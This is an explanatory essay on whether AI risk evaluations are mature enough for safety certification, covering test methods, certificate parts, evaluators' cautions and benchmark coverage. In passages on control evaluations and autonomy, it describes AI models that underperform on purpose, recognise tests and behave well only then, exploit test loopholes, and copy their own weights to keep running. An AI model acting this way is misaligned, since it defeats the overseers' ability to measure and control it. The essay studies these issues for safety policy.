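# Are AI risk evaluations mature enough to support safety certification?

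## What is an AI risk evaluation, and what does a safety certificate assert?

An AI risk evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's dangerous abilities, its harmful tendencies or the strength of its safeguards. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models before release, and some government institutes and independent groups run their own. Most test for severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, or AI agents that escape human control. A safety certificate is an independent body's formal statement that a defined system meets a defined safety requirement under stated conditions.

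An AI risk evaluation produces a finding, and a safety certificate is issued so that people who never saw the finding can rely on it. Certification therefore takes much more than a test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's evaluator, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), says the science is too young for certification. Judging that view requires knowing what evaluators do and what a certificate commits its issuer to.

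### Five kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the automated question set. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, many of which depend on an image. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Small gaps between models mean little on such a test. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, the order of two older models reversed, as Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59.

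In an agent task, the model takes actions instead of answering a question. Evaluators give it "scaffolding" (tools, a prompting procedure and error handling) and let it work through many steps. The AI Security Institute relies heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. These are easy to score because the agent either finds the flag or does not.

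In expert red teaming, specialists work with a model to test how much it can help them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts in biological and chemical defence develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Disagreement of that size is a known weakness of the method, which examines a model in depth but gives results that depend on which experts take part.

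An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI system and without it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a 2024 study of biological attack planning by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation. In that study, differences in the participants' expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model. In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had the model, so there was no comparison group to test their opinion against.

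Finally, safeguard tests check whether attackers can get past a model's protections. These are the refusals it was trained to give and classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and can block them. Anthropic and outside testers attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity "jailbreak", a trick that gets past the protections.

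Evaluators choose among these methods largely by how long they take. The AI Security Institute starts with automated tests, which take a few days, and moves on to manual work if the results look worrying. Full red teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks, which is a long time just before a product launch.

### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes what a model can do when pushed to its limit from what it tends to do by default. To measure ability, testers have to prevent refusals, because a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic therefore ran much of its biology testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 with the harmlessness safeguards removed, though even that version occasionally refused. To measure tendency, testers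 must leave the model as it is. For instance, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 follows an operator's instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than its recent predecessors do, at least where it judges the harm to be low.

The categories overlap. Grey and Segerie note that truthfulness requires both honesty and knowledge, so a model can become more truthful just by learning more facts.

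A safeguard test uses the product as users get it and an adversary who tries to defeat its safeguards. The adversary is usually a person trying to misuse the product. In what Grey and Segerie call control evaluations, the adversary is the AI itself, which testers treat as if it were trying to get around the measures meant to contain it. Good results against one kind of adversary are little evidence of how well the safeguards would work against the other.

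The most reassuring result would be that a model truly lacks a dangerous ability, because then neither a bad tendency nor a broken safeguard could lead the model to use it. If the model has the ability, safety depends entirely on its tendencies and safeguards. Anthropic already treats its leading models as able to help with known biological weapons.

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common ways to argue that a model is below a threshold. The developer can show that the model is weaker than one already judged safe, or that it does not remove some bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The developer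 can also simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and measure the difference.

### The parts of a certificate

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission maintain a settled vocabulary for certification across industries. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Someone selects what to examine, examines it, reviews whether the examination was adequate, decides whether it showed that the requirements are met, and, if so, issues a statement saying so. The statement is a declaration if the product's provider issues it and a certification if a third party does.

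A certifier must be a third party, which means it must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. A consultant who works under a developer's control still counts as the developer. The standard lists regulators who protect consumers among the representatives of users, which makes them second parties, and its vocabulary has no term for attestation by a second party. On a literal reading, a government institute that tests models to protect the public may therefore not qualify as a certifier.

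A usable certificate must specify seven things. Four of them are the object, the requirement, the test method and the pass mark. The object is whatever the certificate covers, which can be almost anything, including a product, process, service, person or organisation. The requirement is a stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. The test method is how the examiner checks whether the object meets the requirement, and the pass mark defines which results count as success.

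The competence of the body doing the work also needs evidence, which accreditation provides. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. The examples in ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* include ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for product certification.

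The last two parts of a certificate are its period of validity and its grounds for withdrawal. During the period of validity, the certifier repeats some of its checks, which is called surveillance. ISO/IEC distinguish withdrawal from suspension, a temporary restriction that may apply to only part of what the certificate covers. *Understanding the status of your certification*, from the British certifier BSI, describes how this works for a company's management system. BSI can suspend a client that does not allow surveillance audits as often as required, and a client that does not fix the problem in time loses the certificate or part of its scope.

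### Audits, licences, safety cases and system cards

People use several related terms interchangeably, including "audit". An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices. Auditors gather evidence on how far the company meets requirements set in advance, and they may report failings without issuing a certificate.

A licence is a type of approval, which Electropedia (2013), an online dictionary of technical standards, defines as permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions. Approval may require only the completion of certain procedures. A government can therefore license an uncertified product or refuse to license a certified one.

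A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one. It addresses the danger that the company's models might work against human intentions. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, evaluation awareness, when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. A certifier could use such an argument as evidence, but the argument does not become a certificate until someone independent accepts it.

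A system card is the developer's own report on what it tested and concluded. Anthropic described its new model as "made safe for general use" in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This statement was at most a declaration in the ISO sense.

### "This model is safe with respect to biological weapons"

Suppose a certifier wanted to assert that sentence about one of Anthropic's models, whose published tests are detailed enough to use as an example.

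The phrase "this model" in a safety certificate can be ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is available to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk biology, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic announced the same arrangement for their successors in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The certifier has to choose whether the certificate covers the weights, Fable or Mythos.

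"Safe" has to be defined by a requirement, and either of two Anthropic thresholds could supply one. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic conservatively treats Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1 and judges that it has not reached CB-2, so the same weights would be "safe" if the requirement were to stay below CB-2, but not if it were to stay below CB-1. The thresholds also don't set an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic estimates that the catastrophic risk from known weapons that remains with its protections in place is low "but still not negligible", and a certifier would have to say whether that is good enough.

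The method has to specify which version of the model the testers used, with what tools and for how long. It also has to stay credible. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores are a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work biologically.

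The pass mark is surprisingly poorly defined. Anthropic sets marks for what it calls notable performance, which are above 0.80 on two long virology tasks and at least the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks and easily beat the experts on the test. From these and other results, Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross CB-1. For CB-2, the company makes a judgement based on many kinds of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November models, agreed that they fall short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Expert judgement may be enough for a developer's internal decision, but if nobody can state a certificate's pass mark in advance, outsiders cannot check whether the certifier applied it fairly. The AI Security Institute wants to define beforehand which results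 in its own work would count as above a threshold, and describes this as a longer-term ambition.

As for the competent body, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, with contributions from outside testers, so the result is a first-party finding, however careful the work was.

It is hard to decide how long a certificate should remain valid, because AI products change after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 7 August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but it altered what a certificate would have described. By 9 November, when a one-year certificate from June would still have had seven months to run, the company had released two successors.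 A certificate can also become outdated when the product is unchanged, because outsiders may find new ways to draw out its abilities or defeat its safeguards.

That suggests a certificate should be withdrawn if someone finds a serious jailbreak, if the weights, safeguards or tools are changed without retesting, if the weights are stolen, if the developer stops giving testers access, or if a key test turns out not to have measured what everyone thought. Withdrawal cancels only the certificate's statement. The developer, or whoever has the power to license the product, decides whether to take it off the market.

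In a safety certificate, an accredited laboratory with no stake in the developer might attest to two test results for Claude Fable 5.1, as released to the public with a given version of its safeguards. The model raised novices' success at a specified set of harmless stand-in tasks by no more than a specified amount, and a specified team of attackers failed to get past the safeguards in a specified number of hours. The certificate would hold for six months, or until the developer changed the product. It would not establish that the product is safe, because somebody would still have to decide whether this much help and this much resistance to attack are acceptable.

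### Model, system, organisation

Much of the confusion over certification is about what is being certified. Certifying a model means certifying its weights, and the evidence for that is testing that makes every effort to elicit the model's abilities. Such a certificate matters most when safeguards cannot be relied on because the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them. By its developer's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 could not get such a certificate for CB-1.

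A deployed system is the model and what surrounds it. Grey and Segerie include the standing instructions, the scaffolding and any databases the model draws on. For misuse, the system also includes the classifiers, the rules on who gets access and the monitoring. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 might in principle earn a certificate that Mythos 5.1 could not. That certificate would lose its meaning if the weights leaked.

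Certifying an organisation means certifying how it works. An assessor would first ask whether the company ran the tests it promised. The Frontier Model Forum lists some organisational considerations that an assessor could also check: whether the company separates the people who test from the people who build, gives testing enough preparation and resources, and makes somebody clearly accountable for decisions based on the results. A draft ISO/IEC standard on certification schemes gives management systems their own annex, separate from products. A company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model if those procedures rely on tests that miss the danger.

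## Why do evaluators say that it is too early to certify?

In February 2024, three months after its launch, the British government's AI Safety Institute (2024) said of its evaluations that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It explained that safety testing was "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice", so its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The institute gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy and left them responsible for what they released. It described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator.

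Evaluators say this partly out of ordinary legal caution, since anyone who tests other people's products wants to limit their liability. The AI Security Institute also gave a scientific reason in its October 2024 essay on early lessons. Its "sense" was that the science was "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning that evaluators could not give confident assurances that a particular system is safe. In the same sentence, the institute called independent evaluations a critical part of getting companies to do their best on safety.

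Much of the essay explains why the testing is hard. The institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out nearly as much ability from a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a weak result in one area was little guide to the others. The institute's red teamers usually tried each scenario only once.

The institute still defended outside testing, for five reasons:

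- Independent evaluators can check what companies claim about their models.
- They can help developers improve safeguards, for instance by reporting specific attacks that work.
- The science advances faster when more groups work on it.
- Governments learn what is coming and can prepare.
- State evaluators can bring in national security expertise.

Most of these benefits remain even if the tests miss a great deal. For example, a developer can repair a safeguard that testers broke, even if they didn't find every way to break it. The exception is checking companies' claims, because confirming that a model lacks some ability is as hard for an outsider as it is for the developer.

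### What the tests lack

Apollo Research, which builds and runs evaluations and works with governments and AI developers, gives the most detailed account of the shortfall in *The Evals Gap* (2024). The "evals gap" is the difference between the evaluations needed for rigorous safety statements and those that exist. Nobody could yet design some of the missing tests. For example, the EU's AI Act classes a model as a systemic risk partly by its "high impact capabilities", but officials had not specified what those were, so evaluators had to guess which tests would identify them. Apollo said its impression, from conversations rather than structured interviews, was that developers, government institutes and academics agreed that existing tests were only spot checks.

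Apollo also struggled to turn noteworthy findings from its tests of OpenAI's o1-preview model into concrete recommendations. It had no well-defined thresholds to compare the findings with, and it worried that the model could do more than the tests had shown.

Apollo expects the gap to widen if nobody works on it, because more capable models can do more things and tests for those things are harder to build. It thinks money, people and time can close the gap. Running evaluations is often only about a tenth of the effort, so Apollo wants funders to pay for developing them, and for a science of evaluations that would teach people how to design good ones at scale. Apollo would benefit from this funding, but it was also telling governments and developers that evaluations like its own could not support the decisions they were basing on them, which would not help it sell those evaluations.

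The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the effects of data and AI on society, argued in *Safety first* (2024) that evaluations cannot determine whether a model is safe. Developers can game them by training on the questions or by choosing which tests to run. Small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may not show how the next will behave. Most fundamentally, a model's safety depends on who uses it, through what product and for what purpose. By comparison, regulators can judge a cancer drug partly because they know roughly how doctors will use it. The objection that safety depends on use would apply even if the science of evaluation were mature, and it is a reason to assess particular uses of a model as well as the model itself.

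The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, concluded that evaluations alone are not enough to establish safety. It considered them most useful for exploring which risks exist, less useful for investigating a particular model or company, and least useful for deciding which models may go on sale. Compulsory tests give companies a reason to optimise for the test, and the report cited Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with software that cheated on emissions tests. Even so, the institute wanted regulators to have the power to block models that appear unsafe, and it was confident that enough effort could overcome many of the problems with evaluations.

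### The view in 2026

None of these bodies has clearly changed its mind. The AI Security Institute still publishes its essay and has added only a note about its new name. In July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), it warned that tests run on small computing budgets may understate what models can do, and that readers should interpret any estimate of cyber risk in light of the computing budget used. The British government is also moving slowly. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the government's plan for the AI assurance industry starts with certifying individual professionals and treats accrediting firms as a longer-term goal. That plan concerns the people who check AI, but a government that does not yet accredit assurance firms is unlikely to be close to certifying models.

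The Ada Lovelace Institute's recent comments are narrower. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reported the institute's warning that there is little evidence on how well current assurance methods work in the public sector. Apollo seems neither to have restated nor withdrawn its claim, though one of its researchers helped write the most authoritative recent judgement on evaluations.

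In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that it was too early to certify AI systems because current methods give unreliable assessments of both what models can do and how they tend to behave. They drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that many tests do not accurately measure the ability they are supposed to measure, that good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that no set of tests run before release can anticipate every way a model might fail. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

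Bengio and colleagues also judged that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Such testing is a central task of the science, which the British institute had called nascent two years earlier.

The international report does not provide fully independent confirmation of the earlier claims, because the AI Security Institute supplied part of its secretariat and the Ada Lovelace Institute was one of its reviewers. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so it cannot be read as recommending against certification.

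According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected that the British institute and its American counterpart do not use standardised methods. Without such methods, two certifiers could examine the same model and reach different verdicts, and a buyer would not know which to believe.

### The argument, premise by premise

None of these bodies sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

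1. A safety certificate asserts that a system poses no unacceptable risk under stated conditions.
2. Evaluations test for only some of the risks that matter.
3. Where evaluations do test for a risk, nobody knows how accurate they are, and in particular how often they miss a danger that is there.
4. Therefore, passing the evaluations does not justify the assertion that a certificate makes.

Either incomplete coverage or unknown accuracy would be enough to defeat the argument for a full certificate. Even a perfect test of whether a model helps with biological weapons provides no evidence about cyberattacks. If evaluators had a test for every risk but didn't know how accurate the tests were, nobody could tell how far to trust a pass.

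The argument assumes that the certifier has little evidence besides evaluations. Incident reports and monitoring of a product in use could fill some of the gaps, but a newly released model has neither, and developers would presumably want the certificate at release.

A defender of certification could also reject the first premise and offer a certificate for something narrower than the absence of unacceptable risk. That would avoid the conclusion even if the tests did not improve. But customers might still read the narrow certificate as a broad one. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) is about this mistake of treating the existence of a test result as sufficient evidence that a product is safe.

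The conclusion that it is too early to certify does not imply that AI systems are unsafe, because an assurance of safety can be true even when evaluations cannot justify it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, argues that the limits of evaluations create uncertainty, but "they do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists".

### Finding a danger and failing to find one

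The argument that it is too early to certify rests in large part on the fact that passing a test shows a model has an ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test computer once has shown that it can break into that computer, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a team working on Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The 5% was a correct measurement of one set-up, but it was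 far below what the model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI abilities, argues more generally that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes an account of how hard the testers tried.

Failing to find a danger is still some evidence that it is absent, as Apollo concedes in a footnote. How much evidence depends on how good the testers are. Suppose that before testing there is a probability *p* that a model has some dangerous ability, that the testers would find it with probability *s* if it were there, and that they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to

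*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a figure chosen only for illustration. If testers who would catch the ability nine times in ten find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, but if testers who would catch it three times in ten find nothing, it falls only to about 15%. Both teams would report the same thing, that they found no dangerous ability. Apollo complains that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried", so a reader can't tell which team's test a report describes.

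Every industry faces this problem, since crash tests and drug trials also sample only a few of the things that could go wrong. But the Ada Lovelace Institute observes that aerospace and medicine have strong theory to support drawing general claims from their tests. Some industries have also had decades to learn how test results relate to real harm.

A regulator needs only one convincing demonstration of danger to block a model, and current tests can sometimes supply it, whereas certification requires somebody to justify the claim that no such danger exists. The Ada Lovelace Institute can therefore distrust evaluations as proof of safety and still want regulators to act on bad results without contradicting itself.

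Even a test result that shows danger needs some interpretation. Success on a stand-in task shows that the model can do that task, but the real attack may be harder. Some experts interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute worried that false alarms would restrict acceptably safe systems.

### "Not yet" or "not with these methods"?

The AI Security Institute, Apollo and the Ada Lovelace Institute all treat the weakness of evaluations as something research can reduce. Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning about catastrophic AI risk, are more pessimistic. They argue that some limits are fundamental to the current approach, in which testers infer what a model can do from how it behaves, so more thorough testing of the same kind would not remove them.

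One such limit is that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's ability. Testers cannot know whether they have found the best prompt, tools or extra training, and a later user may find something better. Models can also learn from material in the conversation, so a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills while attempting it.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluations can forecast what future models will do. Developers look for precursor abilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and count on having time to prepare between the two. But that gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or a single underlying improvement might produce both abilities together, without warning.

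Evaluators' hardest case is an AI that acts on its own against its developers' intentions. To assess misuse, evaluators have to be better than human attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. If the model is the adversary, they have to draw out its abilities as well as the model can use them, and it may be underperforming on purpose. Further training can sometimes reveal a hidden skill, but only if humans have examples to train on, which rules out skills that no human has. Evaluators can set traps that tempt a model to misbehave, but a model that recognises the trap will behave well. A dangerous model might also do damage while the company is training it or using it internally, before any certifier has seen it.

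A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. Three assumptions apply to an existing model: the developer has thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one, and the testers have adequately brought out the model's abilities. Seven more apply to forecasts about future models, including that precursor abilities appear before the dangerous ones and that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable. Under the proposal, if a developer cannot justify its assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests, and regulators could halt development.

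The proposal is much stricter than a disclosure rule. Barnett and Thiergart would stop high-risk development unless these assumptions hold with very high probability, and they see no clear way to justify them for AI systems that act autonomously. The proposal would therefore probably halt a good deal of work at the leading companies. A regulator could adopt the duty to declare assumptions without the automatic halt, and outsiders would at least see which assumptions a safety claim depends on. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, which lays out its claims openly, is a voluntary step in that direction.

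The best reply to their pessimism is that a certificate has to establish only a limited claim. It covers a defined system and not the next model, so the failure of forecasting matters for deciding what to train but hardly affects certification. A certificate against misuse has to cover only what a specified class of attackers could get the model to do while the certificate is valid. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could assess this in principle if they had advantages the attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. The developer would also have to keep the weights secret, since an attacker who had them would have nearly the same advantages as the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state, and that current evaluations fall well short of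 the required standard, so their position on certifying existing models against misuse is also "not yet".

A second part of the reply is that certifiers in other industries don't demand a strict upper bound either. They accept a low enough probability of failure, and evaluators could begin to estimate their own. For example, they could hide a known ability in a model and count how often colleagues who hadn't been told about it find it. That would give an estimate of *s*, at least for the kinds of ability that people know how to plant.

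It would not help much with the autonomous case, because results from planted abilities may not carry over to skills that no human has, or to a model that is actively trying to pass. A certificate that a system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind would have to cover that case too, and there Barnett and Thiergart's argument still stands. Their claim is limited to evidence from behaviour, so one possible way forward is interpretability research, which aims to explain a model from its internal workings. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that these techniques still require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

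## Which risks do current evaluations cover, and which do they leave out?

The argument against certification relies partly on the claim that evaluations test for only some of the risks that matter. Several research groups have checked this by measuring coverage, the share of relevant risks, systems, situations and users that a set of evaluations tests. They take a list of risks, decide which of them each test item addresses, and count the matches. The result depends a good deal on the list and tests they choose, and on how generously they match tests to risks.

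### Counting the questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in six public benchmarks test each capability and propensity named in the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Code names 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and 9 propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. There were 194,955 questions, and five of the six benchmarks appear in the reports of leading developers. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model that agreed with them best, then labelled the whole set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

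More than 100,000 of the questions tested for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). Only 31 were about cyberattacks, 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 were about autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research, or whether it would collude or clash with other AI systems.

Coverage is hard to reduce to a single figure because it depends on how many questions are enough to cover a category. The six benchmarks cover 17 of the 22 categories (77%) if one question is enough, but 6 (27%) if it takes a thousand.

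Measured coverage depends as much on how questions are matched to risks as on the threshold. Prandi and colleagues put 88% of the questions under the broader risk of harmful manipulation because they treated hallucination and bias as components of it. Only 642 questions tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, and a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination.

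The tiny counts for weapons and loss of control, by contrast, understate how much testing is done. Prandi and colleagues' survey of developers' documents shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use a test from SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, but that test is not among the six they analysed. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests, which are often confidential. Their count therefore shows that general-purpose benchmarks cannot support a claim about catastrophic risk, but not that nobody tests for such risks.

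*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 benchmarks built specifically for safety by how much was already known about the risk. Of these, 170 used predefined tests for familiar risks, such as a fixed set of prompts meant to trick a model into a harmful answer. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of a known risk. Five tested problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers rarely consider, such as worse performance on data unlike the training data. Only two were designed to find behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the exact counts as indicative, but coding errors could not plausibly account for the difference between 170 and 2.

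*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks under ten categories of risk. Nine of the categories had at least three benchmarks each, and the tenth, robustness, had none. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions have no real effects. Li and colleagues warn that counts like theirs often overstate how deeply anyone has tested a risk.

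### What developers report and promise

Coverage also depends on which benchmarks developers run. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Scores ranged from 0, for no mention of the topic, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

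Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how the team chose its sample, since it included outside papers because they were about one of the seven topics, whereas a developer scored zero on every topic it left out. Sampling is less likely to explain the decline in developers' reporting over time. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. Reporting on bias picked up in the last quarter studied, the summer of 2025, but reporting on environmental impact did not.

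Most certifiers would not count environmental impact as a safety risk, but it shows that a developer can stop reporting something it knows how to report. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay", and that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

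In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their December 2025 assessment, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They named categories in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking, and did not say how they would notice other risks. The scores cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that in practice.

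### Types of risk

Companies name fairly similar categories of risk. Bengio and colleagues found that most frameworks address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and models that act autonomously. Only a minority address risks such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. In 2025, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, models whose aims conflict with their developers' intentions, and models that copy themselves.

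Evaluations can leave gaps even in a well-covered category. The AI Security Institute found that a low score in one area of cybersecurity is weak evidence about the others, yet a developer that tested only one area could truthfully report that it had tested for cyber risk. Li and colleagues found something similar across categories when they ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an agreement score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four benchmarks are too few to prove much, but the result gives no support for using one safety score as a substitute for another.

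Evaluations cover autonomy better than the zeros in Prandi and colleagues' results suggest. Li and colleagues list six benchmarks for it, including RepliBench, whose 86 tasks test whether an agent can obtain computing power, copy its own weights and keep itself running. Persuasion is a newer concern for developers, though the AI Security Institute was already studying in 2024 how far AI systems can manipulate people's beliefs.

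Current evaluations provide much less coverage of harms that develop over a long relationship or appear as a pattern across many people. A tester can check how a model replies to one message from a lonely user, but emotional dependence builds over months. Unfairness to a group may not show in any single answer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

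Concentration of power hardly appears in these counts, and it is not among the EU's 22 categories. Reuel and colleagues set it aside, along with trust and inequality, because such effects depend on how people deploy a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) separates "emergent social phenomena", which are spread across society but connected to particular AI systems, from structural risks, which arise as AI changes institutions and incentives. A product certificate might eventually cover some of one system's effects on its users, but it is hard to see how it could cover a structural risk, because every developer contributes a little to that risk.

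### One model or many agents

Of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 test a model with isolated messages, but products hold long conversations, remember earlier ones and use tools. Ziosi and colleagues make the same complaint about companies' frameworks, which focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover less systematically who has access to it and what it is connected to.

Evaluation results can change considerably when several agents are connected. In SafeAgents, a benchmark Li and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator. In another benchmark, AgentLeak, checking only the group's final output missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because the agents had leaked information in messages to one another.

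Li and colleagues count nine benchmarks for multi-agent risk, more than for any other category. All nine run in sandboxes and give the agents limited tools. None tests whether one agent's failure would spread through a network of deployed agents, and a company that certified each agent separately would have no evidence about that risk.

### Before and after release

Most of this testing takes place around a model's release, though the AI Security Institute also tests some models afterwards. In 2024 it described a better approach, which is to repeat the tests whenever something important changes, such as when a developer adds web search or an outsider discovers a new way to improve the model's performance.

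Monitoring after release seems patchy. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they were using, and a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. These figures cover companies that use AI and makers of medical tools, so they are weak evidence about the leading developers, which monitor their own products for misuse.

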